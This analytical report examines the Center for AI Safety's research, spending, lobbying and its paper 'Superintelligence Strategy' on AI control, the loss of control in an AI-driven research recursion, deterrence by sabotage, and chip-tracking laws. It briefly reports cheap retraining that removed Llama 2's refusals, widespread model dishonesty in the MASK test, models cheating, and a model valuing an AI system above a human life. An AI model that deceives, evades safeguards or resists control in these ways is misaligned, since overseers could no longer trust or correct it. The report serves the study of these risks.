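The partnership with Scale AI and the wish to reach policymakers could explain most of the extra tests in 2025 without any loss of faith. Lost faith is a more plausible explanation for why the 2026 methods have so little to do with catastrophic risk, but the evidence is only two papers, and the researchers may instead have thought that political bias and AI wellbeing deserved more attention.

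### The compute cluster and training programs

The Center supports far more technical research than it conducts. In 2023 it spent $2.8 million on the compute cluster, according to Impala, or about $44,000 for each of the 63 projects that more than 200 researchers ran on it. In a survey, 70% of users said their projects would not have been possible at the same scale without the cluster. One of the supported papers showed that a few hundred dollars was enough to retrain Meta's Llama 2 model so that it refused fewer than 1% of harmful instructions. Another described a lie detector that asks a model unrelated questions after a suspected lie.

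The Center for AI Safety now accepts new outside users on its cluster only if they have an AI safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of Eric and Wendy Schmidt. On a separate form, *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, the Center says it is not taking applications at all and mentions "limited capacity". Neither notice has a date.

These limits are the best evidence that the Center has reduced its technical work, but there are other possible explanations. The cluster's A100 chips date from 2020, and as models grow, the same chips can support fewer projects. The restriction applies only to outsiders, so the Center's own researchers may be using the capacity instead. And if the Center has been relying on Schmidt Sciences to choose good projects, it may have narrowed access mainly to avoid reviewing applications itself.

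Field-building cost another $1.2 million in 2023, and much of it was technical. The Center trained 291 students in its machine learning safety course and met more than 1,000 researchers at conference events. But it also formed a consortium of 25 legal scholars and policy researchers on AI safety and law. The Center's work was already this broad in 2022, its first year. According to Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety*, that year it ran a workshop that drew over 140 papers and a competition on detecting hidden functions in AI models that drew over 1,200 submissions. It also launched a fellowship for philosophers.

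The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Field Building* page describes its newest program, a three-month AI Fellowship on the effects of advanced AI and the "institutions and policies" that could help societies respond. An earlier copy of the page does not include the fellowship. The technical competitions of 2022 are now among the past projects, as is the Philosophy Fellowship, a seven-month program on the societal implications of AI. The new fellowship looks more like a successor to that program, with more emphasis on policy, than a replacement for technical training.

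The Center still offers its technical course and $2,000 scholarships for students who find a mentor in machine learning safety. It also advertises SafeBench, a competition with $250,000 in prizes for new safety benchmarks. It is unclear how many of these programs are still running, because the Center's list of active projects also includes a call for questions for *Humanity's Last Exam*, which came out in January 2025.

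### Spending and staff

The Action Fund's spending grew from $139,139 in 2023, its first half-year, to $2,394,762 in 2024, while its staff grew from two people to four, according to Siviq, a database of nonprofit tax filings. It had registered in September 2023 to lobby the federal government with its own employees, but most of its 2024 spending went to outsiders: $501,237 to lobbyists, $476,914 for legal services and $765,098 in other professional fees.

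The payments to lobbyists are the clearest measure of the Action Fund's political work, but they exclude the time its own staff spent on lobbying. They also combine lobbying in Washington and California, where the Action Fund was co-sponsoring SB 1047. That campaign ended when the governor vetoed the bill in September 2024, so spending for that year may have been unusually high.

The Center also grew. Its revenue rose from $6.7 million in 2022 to $10.2 million in 2024, and its assets from $5.9 million to $12.6 million, according to Cause IQ and Lucido's *Center for AI Safety Inc*. The Action Fund raised about $3.6 million in 2024, roughly a quarter of the two organizations' combined total, assuming neither passed money to the other.

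At least through 2024, the Center did not have to shrink its research to pay for politics. Donors can deduct gifts to the Center from their taxable income, but not gifts to the Action Fund. Someone who gives to a lobbying group also might not have given the same money to a research group.

It is much harder to tell how the Center divides its own budget. On Form 990, charities report expenses in categories such as salaries and legal fees and describe their largest programs, but they don't have to separate alignment research from work on deterrence. The 2023 program entries on Impala cover the cluster and field-building and give no separate figure for the Center's own research. Part of the Center's policy spending therefore can't be separated from its research spending, and the Action Fund's budget is only a minimum for what the two organizations spend on political work.

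The Center's best-paid employees in 2024 included a policy lead, who earned $213,000, and three research engineers, who earned between $144,000 and $192,000, according to Lucido. This confirms that the Center had its own policy staff in addition to the Action Fund's, and shows that it was still paying well for technical skill. But a list of the highest salaries doesn't show how many people worked on policy and how many did technical work.

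### Addition or replacement

The record up to the end of 2024 suggests that the Center was much more likely adding political work to its technical research than replacing that research. The Action Fund's spending grew seventeenfold in a year in which the Center published as many technical papers as before and ended with more than twice the assets it had held two years earlier. The increase in testing came only in 2025, after the largest known jump in political spending. If the Center had moved into politics because it lost faith in technical methods, its research would probably have changed first or at about the same time. But papers often come out many months after the work starts, so the order is only weak evidence against that explanation.

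The financial figures end in 2024, before *Superintelligence Strategy* and the Washington institute. The evidence for 2025 and 2026 is mostly publications, and it suggests that the Center's technical work has changed in kind. The Center puts more of its technical effort into measuring what AI can do, and its newest methods are less directly related to controlling dangerous systems. The limits on the cluster could be a sign that state strategy is replacing technical work, but only if the Center imposed them to free money or staff for state strategy, and nothing in the public record shows that it did.

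The same people also do both kinds of work. *AI Deterrence by Betrayal* has eight authors, six of whom co-authored at least one of the Center's technical papers in 2026. Devin Kim co-authored two of those papers before becoming the Center's president in June. Hendrycks reported working five unpaid hours a week for the Action Fund in 2024, and co-authored all six of the Center's technical papers that year. Those five hours don't include any strategy work for the Center itself. State strategy has clearly taken some of the researchers' time, but they have kept doing technical research.

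## What the Center's strategy paper says about controlling AI

*Superintelligence Strategy*, which Hendrycks published with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in March 2025, is more direct evidence of what the Center's leaders think alignment research can achieve than the Center's budgets and other papers. Its longer version for experts assesses how well developers can control AI now, explains why control would probably fail if AI took over AI research, and describes how states might eventually build superintelligence anyway. Schmidt and Wang do not lead the Center, so the paper does not reflect only its leaders' beliefs. But Hendrycks is the first author, and many of the paper's ideas appear in work he wrote years earlier.

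### Tame and wicked problems

The strategy paper uses a distinction from Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who in 1973 described many problems of social planning as "wicked". A tame problem, such as proving a theorem, can be extremely hard, but it has a clear goal, and people can tell when they have reached it. A wicked problem has no final solution and needs continual management. Nobody can fully define what a solution must do, each attempt changes the problem, and nobody can fully test a remedy before using it. Fraud is a wicked problem because criminals respond to each new safeguard by trying something else.

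A table in the paper separates wicked problems from "tame technical subproblems". The tame subproblems include training AI systems to refuse harmful requests and preparing cyberattacks on AI datacenters. The wicked problems include deterrence, nonproliferation and competition between states. The paper concludes that managing the risks of AI "is not primarily a technical challenge".

That sentence is about how much of the job is technical, and does not mean the technical part is hopeless. Calling a problem tame suggests that engineers can solve it. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger thezvi agrees that the tame subproblems are probably solvable but points out that developers are not doing very well even on these. Users can still trick every AI system into ignoring its safeguards, unless its developer makes it much less useful. Hendrycks and his co-authors are more impressed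 by the progress, and cite systems that withstood tens of thousands of such attempts before one succeeded.

The same division runs through the rest of the paper. The table below applies it to five of the authors' goals.

| Goal | What engineers can build | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Keep AI chips from smugglers | Chips that check their location and shut down in the wrong country | Inspections, penalties and cooperation between rivals |
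| Keep AI models from thieves | Stronger authentication and tighter limits on access | Employees who leak out of conviction or under foreign pressure |
| Keep terrorists from using AI | Refusal training, filters and circuit breakers | Identity checks, liability, and agreements not to release the most dangerous models |
| Control a single AI system | Training methods and changes to a model's internal activity | Deciding whose values it should follow, and getting developers to apply the methods carefully |
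| Control AI that does AI research | Isolation, monitoring and better control of each model | Upgrading every safeguard as the AI changes, and accepting the delay |

The Center's strategy paper uses the word "intractable" twice in passages that bear on alignment. It says that complete assurances for chips, computers and AI systems may be intractable, and that a universal solution for how AI should behave in every situation is intractable. Both statements are about perfect solutions, and the paper never estimates how much risk another year of work would remove. It recommends combining imperfect defenses, which makes sense only if each one does some good.

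### Control of a single system

Hendrycks and his co-authors think developers can control today's individual AI systems reasonably well, though imperfectly, by combining two kinds of methods and applying them carefully throughout a system's development. Output control rewards a model for good behavior and penalizes it for bad behavior. They worry that this may be superficial, like teaching a psychopath to lie more convincingly to a parole board. Representation control, which includes the Center's own technique from 2023, changes the model's internal activity directly.

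This verdict is generous given the Center's own experiments. In the same month, its researchers reported widespread dishonesty in the MASK test, which changing the models' internal representations did not fully fix. The strategy paper itself mentions that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, valued the existence of an OpenAI system above the life of a middle-class American. "Reasonable" control must therefore mean something weaker than a model reliably having the values its developers want. It might mean that people can usually notice and correct a model's bad behavior before it does great harm.

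This assessment also applies only to the models of early 2025. The paper calls the methods "only moderately dependable" and says they must improve as AI does. Even so, people who had given up on alignment would probably have described its results less favorably.

### Ten thousand artificial researchers

*Superintelligence Strategy* treats an "intelligence recursion" as a much greater concern. The term means fully autonomous AI research in which a population of AIs designs the next generation. AI that only assists human researchers doesn't count, however much of the work it does.

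The Center's strategy paper describes a hypothetical AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times the pace of a human, and then 10,000 copies of it. Together the copies would do as much work as a million people, so in one day they would do what would take one person about 2,700 years.

AI copies that did a million times the labor of one person would not make the whole field a million times faster. *Superintelligence Strategy* considers a speedup of only ten times, which would still fit a decade of AI development into one year. If the field already had 10,000 human researchers of the same quality, the copies would increase its labor about a hundredfold. If progress then became only ten times faster, each tenfold increase in labor would have sped it up about threefold. Diminishing returns on this scale are plausible because researchers duplicate one another's work and their experiments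 need chips as well as ideas.

In arguing for export controls, "Superintelligence Strategy" says that computing power is the dominant factor in AI performance and reports a correlation of more than 95% between the two. If that is right, chips could be a serious bottleneck, and a million virtual researchers sharing a fixed supply of them might spend much of their time waiting for experiments to finish. The paper has no evidence that the speedup would be tenfold rather than twofold or fiftyfold.

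But even a tenfold speedup would make oversight very difficult. If a safety review took three months, AI would advance in that time as much as it now does in two and a half years, so the system under review would be out of date.

### Why control would probably fail

*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that if people start a "full-throttle" recursion, even with the best existing safeguards, "losing control is highly likely and the default".

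Today's safeguards are not reliable enough to start a recursion with. People can control a recursion only if they control its first step, and small failures could accumulate after that. Suppose each generation of AI has an independent 95% chance of leaving the next one under control. The chance of still having control would be about 60% after ten generations and about 36% after twenty. A 99% chance after ten generations would require 99.9% reliability at every step.

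Researchers also could not safely test the later stages. Engineers usually make a technology safe by building it, watching it fail and fixing it. A large test of a late-stage recursion could itself cause the disaster, and a small test might miss abilities that appear only later.

Speed makes both problems worse, because a safeguard that works for one generation may not work for the next. Thorough human review would help, but the strategy paper acknowledges that it would limit machines to human speed. The paper predicts that AIs themselves will have to research better safeguards.

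Finally, competition would tempt states to accept more risk. Safeguards take chips and time that a project could use to move faster. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that officials may tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control if the alternative is falling behind a rival. It contrasts this with the limit of three in a million that the physicist Arthur Compton set when Manhattan Project scientists feared that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. A 10% risk is about 33,000 times as high. If three states each took an independent 10% risk, the chance that at least one of them lost control would be 27%.

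Competition between states is dangerous even if alignment isn't hard, because a state with excellent alignment methods might still skip them to save six months. In 2023, Hendrycks had the same worry that companies would not adopt such methods.

### How strong the argument is

The difficulty of testing is the most convincing part of the argument, because trial and error works badly when one error can be permanent, at almost any speed of AI progress. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes the related point that institutions would have no time for long deliberation and slow trial and error if AI progress accelerated sharply. This suggests that governments would be poorly placed to step in if technical control failed, though it is not independent evidence that it would fail.

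The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that safeguards would fall behind. A recursion would speed up research on both safety and capabilities. In the simple model of delay and research, a tenfold increase in both rates would leave the odds that a solution comes first unchanged. If capabilities advanced ten times as fast and alignment only three times as fast, even odds would fall to 3 to 10, a probability of 23%. It is reasonable to expect some lag, because human inspection can't speed up much and dangerous tests are off limits, but *Superintelligence Strategy* does not estimate how large the lag would be.

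*Superintelligence Strategy* also gives no probability for "highly likely." It reports no experiment or formal model to support the phrase, which is best read as informed judgment. The claim applies only to the safeguards that existed in early 2025 and to a recursion that runs at full speed. Someone could fully accept it and still expect better safeguards, or a slower recursion, to work.

*Superintelligence Strategy* is therefore consistent in being optimistic about single systems and pessimistic about a recursion. It predicts that alignment will come too late if states race. That is a strong reason to try to prevent a race, but not a reason to stop alignment research, which would be useful whether or not a race was prevented. The prediction also doesn't specify when a recursion might begin.

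Other parts of the paper fit better with the idea that the authors had lost interest in alignment. A summary pairs each of six threats with a response, and the response to losing control of a recursion is deterrence. The summary does not list alignment research as a response to any of the six, although the chapter on nonproliferation discusses it as one kind of safeguard. An appendix suggests ways to measure progress, including the share of computing power that a recursion project uses to upgrade its safeguards. So the authors do want this technical work done, but they would not rely on it to stop a race.

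### What the delay is for

The Center's strategy paper predicts that deterrence will produce a standoff that "postpones the emergence of superintelligence". Wanting to delay superintelligence does not prove that someone is hopeful about controlling it, since a person who thought that AI would inevitably kill everyone might still want the extra years of life.

The paper's conclusion is better evidence. *Superintelligence Strategy* says the standoff should not last for decades. It describes a future in which AI makes many countries richer, their leaders see more to gain from trade than from conflict, and relations between the great powers improve. States could then begin a slow recursion under international supervision, with a low tolerance for risk and an agreement on how to share the benefits. This recursion would eventually produce superintelligence. thezvi similarly understands the proposal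 as an attempt to put off superintelligence until the world is ready for it.

This ending would make little sense if the paper assumed that nobody could ever control a recursion, because it would then be recommending a slower route to the same disaster.

It also asks a great deal of technical research. The authors want the world to keep its tolerance for risk near Compton's three in a million. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, measure reliability in "nines", with 90% counting as one nine, 99% as two, and so on. For a probability of success p, the number of nines is

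k = −log₁₀(1 − p).

Compton's limit corresponds to about 5.5 nines. A project that will probably lose control has less than a third of a nine. In principle, layers of defense could close much of this gap. Six independent layers that each failed 10% of the time would all fail only once in a million attempts. But an AI clever enough to get past one layer might get past the others for the same reason, so real layers would not be independent. Researchers would need far better methods than they had in 2025 to get near Compton's limit, and the paper's conclusion depends on such methods being possible.

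The paper is less clear about who would develop them. Most of the uses it describes for the extra time are political or practical. States could agree on ways to verify one another's projects, protect their infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. The paper says that any future recursion should come after "extensive preparation and oversight", but it does not set out a research program for the standoff. The Center might think that alignment research will continue without its encouragement, or that better politics matters more.

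Hendrycks and his co-authors wanted to persuade officials, and they criticize the "doomer" outlook by name, so a hopeful ending helps their case whether or not they fully believe it. The ending also takes up only part of one paragraph. It is good evidence that Hendrycks was not publicly despairing about alignment in 2025, but weaker evidence of what he privately thought.

Hendrycks's later call for an indefinite pause does not settle the matter either. In the strategy paper, he and his co-authors rejected a voluntary moratorium because militaries want the capabilities that would trigger it, and because no state could be sure that its rivals had stopped. Both objections are about enforcement, so he could have changed his mind about them by November 2026 without changing his mind about whether researchers can learn to control AI.

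### What Hendrycks wrote before the turn

Hendrycks had been describing safety as a social problem since before he founded the Center, so this description doesn't suggest that he had lost faith in technical work by the time the Center went into politics.

Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* mainly for machine learning researchers and mostly about technical problems. In the introduction, however, they named competitive pressure as one of three sources of danger, along with starting safety research too late and the unfamiliar complexity of machine learning systems. They described how Boeing cut corners on the 737 MAX to keep up with competitors before two crashes within five months killed 346 people. They predicted that companies might lobby against regulation and that governments might hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind other countries.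 Five years later, Hendrycks gave corporate obstruction as his reason for wanting a pause.

The 2021 paper also says that aligning AI with human values means overcoming "societal as well as technical challenges", and that policy work would be "integral to safe deployment". It argues that technical and policy work complement each other, since regulators can set stricter and more practical standards if researchers have already developed methods for companies to use. It also argues that nobody can work both hastily and prudently, which is an early version of the case for buying time.

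The following year, Hendrycks and Mazeika went further, describing safety as an "emergent property" of a whole system that includes companies, regulators and social pressures as well as machines. They wrote that people who study accidents have largely stopped looking for a single root cause and instead ask how multiple factors combined to produce a failure. Their own list of factors includes competition, regulation, the quality of an organization's leadership, and safety culture, meaning how the people who build a system regard safety. They named an AI arms race as a risk to society, and warned that even if researchers solved alignment, malicious people could still use AI to cause great harm. This covers the three dangers at the center of the strategy paper: rival states, terrorists and loss of control.

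They also thought it more realistic to keep reducing vulnerabilities than to look for perfect solutions. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) repeats the point and warns that solutions that seem airtight may still have undiscovered flaws. Two years later, the strategy paper rejected a "monolithic airtight solution" for controlling a recursion. Hendrycks evidently did not believe in perfect technical fixes before 2025, so this was not a change in his view.

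Hendrycks's ratings of particular problems were also moderate. In 2022, he and a co-author wrote *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of posts that named the social side of safety as one of its three pillars. In the fifth post, they rated problems by importance, neglectedness and tractability, with up to three dots for each. Making models honest, making them averse to seeking power, and teaching them to make moral decisions each received two dots for tractability, while building AI that can do original moral philosophy received only one. All four problems received three dots for both importance and neglectedness.

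According to the explanations, which are more informative than the dots, research on honesty was at an early stage but had made some progress. Work on power-seeking had plenty of easy gains left because almost nobody had tried it. One possible objection, listed without endorsement, was that no military would want an AI that avoids power "unless there is international coordination". The strategy paper is in large part an attempt to bring about such coordination.

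The two dots in 2022 rated how much progress further work would bring, while "moderately dependable" in 2025 describes how well the methods already work. Still, neither suggests that Hendrycks went from confidence to despair.

Hendrycks's idea of tractability also helps explain why the Center kept building tests. He and Mazeika wrote that a problem is more likely to be tractable once researchers can measure it with benchmarks and show progress on them. By this standard, MASK and CheatBench could make honesty and cheating easier to work on. The increase in testing in 2025 fits the research strategy Hendrycks had recommended three years earlier, though it might look like a retreat from fixing models.

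### The essay against mechanistic interpretability

Two months after the strategy paper, Hendrycks criticized mechanistic interpretability, one of the best-known approaches to AI safety. This research tries to explain a neural network's behavior by identifying its small parts and working out what each one does. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argued that years of effort had failed to provide insight into how AI behaves, and blamed a flawed assumption underlying the field.

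The strategy paper dates from a time when experts disagreed sharply about interpretability. In March 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind announced that they were giving less priority to sparse autoencoders, their main tool for splitting a model's activity into parts that people can interpret. A month later, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for more work on interpretability and predicted something like an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years.

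Hendrycks's doubts about interpretability were specific and predated this essay, so they don't show that he had soured on technical safety. When the Alignment Newsletter covered *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* in 2021, he explained that he and his co-authors had deliberately avoided a broad call for "interpretability". They preferred narrower problems they considered more tractable and more neglected, such as making models honest and detecting unexpected abilities. *Pragmatic AI Safety* also argued that neural networks are complex systems, which nobody can fully understand by studying their parts one at a time.

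Hendrycks was somewhat more hopeful about the general goal in 2022, when he and Mazeika included transparency among their research problems and imagined tools that would let people predict a model's behavior without testing it. The 2025 essay is harsher, at least about one way of building such tools. But the strategy paper still recommends representation control, which also works on a model's internal activity.

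### What was new in 2025

The belief that safety is a social as well as a technical process predates the Center's turn to state strategy. Hendrycks, the Center's director, published it in 2021, before the Center existed and four years before *Superintelligence Strategy*. He had thought alignment research insufficient from the start, so the Center's leaders did not need to lose faith in it to reach the same conclusion.

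By 2025, Hendrycks thought that controlling AI that does AI research was the most formidable problem of control, and that existing methods would probably fail at it. It had not been among the four research problems of 2021 or the eight hazards that Hendrycks and Mazeika listed in 2022, which range from weapons and deception to the erosion of human skills.

Hendrycks's tone also became more urgent. In 2022, he and Mazeika wrote that existential risks from AI "may be low-probability and future-oriented", a phrase that would seem out of place in the strategy paper. The comparison exaggerates the change, because the 2022 phrase describes the overall risk, while the 2025 prediction is about what would happen if people started a full-speed recursion. Hendrycks was also writing for a different audience. *Pragmatic AI Safety*, which he co-wrote, says that much of the academic audience for *Unsolved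 Problems in ML Safety* would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk, so some of the early restraint was probably tactical.

Hendrycks already held this view of safety in 2022, when he used it to argue for benchmarks, competitions and a better research culture. The view alone therefore can't explain why the Center took up deterrence and lobbying when it did. He needed another reason to put scarce time into state strategy as well. He may have come to expect a recursion sooner, or seen that governments were finally willing to listen.

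## How much time deterrence, chip tracking and legislation need

Someone who expects dangerous AI within a year has little reason to start a project that takes five years. The measures that the leaders of the Center for AI Safety chose are therefore some evidence of their timelines, provided each measure's lead time is known. The lead time they could reasonably have expected matters more than the actual one. For example, supporters of a bill that stalls in Congress for two years may have hoped to pass it in six months.

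### Deterrence without a treaty

In their strategy paper, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) already describes the position of the AI superpowers, and that it can work "without lengthy treaty negotiations" once governments recognize it. In their view, MAIM therefore doesn't depend on long timelines, even though nuclear deterrence took decades of diplomacy to become stable.

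Their reason is that sabotage is easy and defending against it takes years. An intelligence agency needs only one undisclosed flaw in Slack or the iPhone to spy on most AI companies. Hackers could then degrade a training run in ways that look like ordinary bugs, and if that failed, a missile could reach any datacenter above ground. Burying a datacenter takes three to five times as long as building a normal one, which adds several years, and a rival could sabotage the site during construction. If this is right, short timelines strengthen the case for MAIM, because states would not have time to bury their datacenters.

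Some of the preparation takes time. A threat deters only governments that know about it, and Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, concede that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation. They expect this to change as security officials understand the stakes, but they don't say when. Persuading officials in Washington and Beijing is the main prerequisite, and it could take months or many years.

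Sabotage also needs groundwork. The strategy paper compares it to Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2009 and 2010. American and Israeli planners reportedly began that operation around 2006. An AI company is probably an easier target than a guarded nuclear plant. Hendrycks and Khoja, a researcher at the Center, also point out that intelligence agencies and military hackers already routinely spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks. Even so, a state that waited for a crisis before looking for a way in might be too late.

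The more stable version of MAIM would take much longer to build. It includes shared rules that rank acts of sabotage by seriousness, inspections of datacenters, and off-switches that several states control together. The strategy paper compares such arrangements to the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses, which came 23 years after the first Soviet nuclear test. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that the rough version will hold off destabilizing projects for "some years" while states work toward one they can verify.

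So the basic form of MAIM would be useful even if dangerous AI arrived next year, as long as governments understood it by then. A verified form would probably come too late for dangerous AI that arrived in the next few years.

### Whether a rival would notice in time

David Abecassis, a critic of MAIM, argues that an intelligence recursion, or fully autonomous AI research, could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Rivals would then not have time to respond, so declaring a recursion a red line would be useless.

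Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from the start of a recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which they consider plenty. Suppose, for illustration, that spies need two months to detect a recursion and leaders need another month to decide how to respond. A three-week recursion would be over before anyone noticed, while a year-long one would leave nine months for sabotage. But "months to years" also includes a recursion of three or four months, which would leave a month at most.

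If a recursion would be too fast, Hendrycks and Khoja would have states draw the line earlier, at an activity that comes well before superintelligence. This is sensible, but a rival can enforce an earlier line only if it can see what is happening in foreign datacenters. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on new inspections and verification for that, which are the slowest part of their plan.

They also argue that deterrence can start before states agree on exact red lines. American generals have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never said exactly how bad the attack would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the US power grid. This is a good argument against waiting for a treaty. The comparison is weaker on detection, because a recursion, unlike a blackout, could run for weeks with no visible change outside the building.

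This dispute is only about how long a recursion would last. Hendrycks and Khoja could give the same reply whether they expected one to begin in 2027 or in 2040, so their reply shows how fast they think AI will progress near the end, but very little about their timelines.

### Chip measures that can start quickly

Several of the strategy paper's compute security proposals could begin within months. Sellers would apply for a license that names the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer, though exporters with good records might only have to report resales and relocations. Hendrycks and colleagues say officials can introduce these rules "swiftly" because the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security already runs a licensing system. More inspectors could then visit datacenters to check that the chips are still there.

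After a firmware update, which changes a chip's low-level code but not its hardware, chips can also help report their own location. A server in a known place sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. For example, a one-millisecond round trip through optical fiber means the chip is within about 100 kilometers.

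Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has shown how fast chip tracking can be introduced. In 2025 it released Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers prove where their chips are and produces records used in government audits. By November 2026 the tool covered more than 100,000 datacenter chips, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nvidia then announced that it would make the tool mandatory for companies outside the United States that rent out its chips, but gave no start date (Voltgrid News, *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs*, 2026). The tool can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, which is precise enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, and that is mostly what export officials need to know.

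The politics of chip tracking has taken longer than the engineering. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in a bill before Congress "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia staff privately told him they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

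### Chip features that arrive with new hardware

Manufacturers can add other protections, such as tamper-evident seals or motion sensors, only as they make a chip. Hendrycks and colleagues expect stronger security features to spread gradually as owners replace old hardware.

How long chip tracking would take to become widespread depends on how fast the world's total computing power is growing. Suppose every new chip had a tracking feature from today. If total computing power doubled each year and nobody retired old chips, half of it would have the feature after one year and about 88% after three. If the total stayed level and each chip lasted five years, it would take two and a half years to cover half. Engineers would also need time to design the feature, so a realistic lead time is perhaps three to five years. That would make tracking nearly useless to someone who was sure that dangerous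 AI would arrive in 2027.

*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that AI companies protect their models from terrorists and from employees who might leak them, but it rejects security strong enough to stop a superpower's spies. It says that closing every route for espionage "could take years of extreme focus". A few years of work would matter less to a leader with a long timeline, so this impatience looks like a sign of a short one.

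It is a weak sign, though, because the paper has other objections to the measure and might have rejected it even if it took only six months. Companies would have to let go many of their foreign researchers and move the rest to an isolated site, which would slow American AI down. Strong security would also make it harder for rivals to spy on and sabotage American projects, and MAIM depends on rivals being able to do both.

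The paper also recommends building more chip factories in Western countries, which takes at least as long. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund lobbies for federal money to build them in the United States. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, announced its first factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. A leader who was certain that dangerous AI would arrive within three years would have little reason to support building a new factory.

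### The chip-tracking bill in Congress

The Chip Security Act is the clearest example of how long it takes to turn such ideas into law. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with Foster and other members of both parties. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location checks on exported AI chips. In July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) extended that deadline to one year.

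In June 2026, Huizenga offered a later version as an amendment to the annual defense bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The table compares the original bill's deadlines with the amendment's, all counted from the day the measure becomes law.

| Step | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce reports on possible methods | No such step | 210 days |
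| Commerce proposes a rule | No such step | 270 days |
| Exported chips need a basic security measure | 180 days | 1 year |
| Commerce assesses stronger measures | 1 year | 2 years |
| Last date for requiring stronger measures | 3 years | 4 years |

The later version is also looser. The original bill would have required location checks, while the amendment would allow regular inspections or signed statements from trusted companies instead. Under the amendment, the department could also choose whether to require stronger measures, which the original would have made mandatory once the department judged them appropriate.

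The bill has wide support. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*) on March 26, 2026 (Congressional Budget Office, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act*, 2026). On December 3, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to put it and two other chip bills into the defense bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the measures needed. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures will probably become law, though they had not by early December.

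If the president signed them that month and the June deadlines survived, chips would need basic protection by December 2027 and might not need anything stronger until the end of 2030. If Congress had quickly passed the original bill from May 2025, basic protection could have been required by the end of that year. The delay has been about two years, three-quarters of it spent waiting for Congress to act.

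These delays alarm people with very short timelines. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, complains that some of the bill's deadlines are longer than the author's own AI timelines, and says of a requirement that starts in December 2027, "I don't know if we'd survive." But Rehman still wants the bill to pass and asks readers to press the Commerce Department to move faster than the bill requires. Support for a slow measure is therefore poor evidence of a long timeline when the measure is already under way and supporting it takes little effort.

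The other two bills would work sooner. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and others as powerful, for at least 18 months. A ban needs no new technology, so it could have an effect almost at once, but it could lapse by the middle of 2028. The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment and give allied countries 150 days to bring their rules into line.

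The Commerce Department recently issued rules on remote access to AI servers without waiting for Congress, and Nvidia says it will apply them worldwide (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Enforcement is still a problem. Nvidia's chief executive told senators on December 3 that he believes smugglers are getting computers with his company's chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

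The Action Fund advocates for this kind of policy, but the June amendment would give it only part of what it wants. The amendment would allow but not require the Commerce Department to keep a record of exported chips, much like the registry the Action Fund proposes. It also states that it does not direct the department to require kill switches, geofencing, or location checks that need physical changes to a chip. To get hardware that shuts itself down abroad, the Action Fund would probably need another law, which would take more time.

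### Two attempts in California

California moved faster than Congress. SB 1047, which the Action Fund co-sponsored, was introduced in February 2024, and the state Senate passed it in May. In August, after AI companies objected, its author, Scott Wiener, accepted amendments that dropped a proposed new state agency, and both houses approved the final version by the end of the month. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September, less than eight months after its introduction.

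If Newsom had signed the bill, most of its requirements would have started in January 2025 and independent audits a year later, so its sponsors could have hoped for a first effect within 11 months of its introduction. The bill's threshold for training compute was higher than any developer had reached when Wiener introduced it. The sponsors must have thought models above it were likely to appear within a few years, which is evidence that they expected AI to grow rapidly in scale. But a model above that threshold is not necessarily dangerous.

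After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice on regulating frontier AI, and they published their report in June 2025. Wiener had introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, that January, and he expanded it to include many of their recommendations. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect in January 2026.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Unlike SB 1047, it does not require developers to build in a way to shut down their models. The attorney general can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking the rules but gets no new power to sue over a catastrophe itself. Two of SB 1047's sponsors, Encode and Economic Security California Action, also sponsored SB 53, along with a newer group called the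 Secure AI Project. The Action Fund, which had sponsored SB 1047, was not a sponsor of SB 53.

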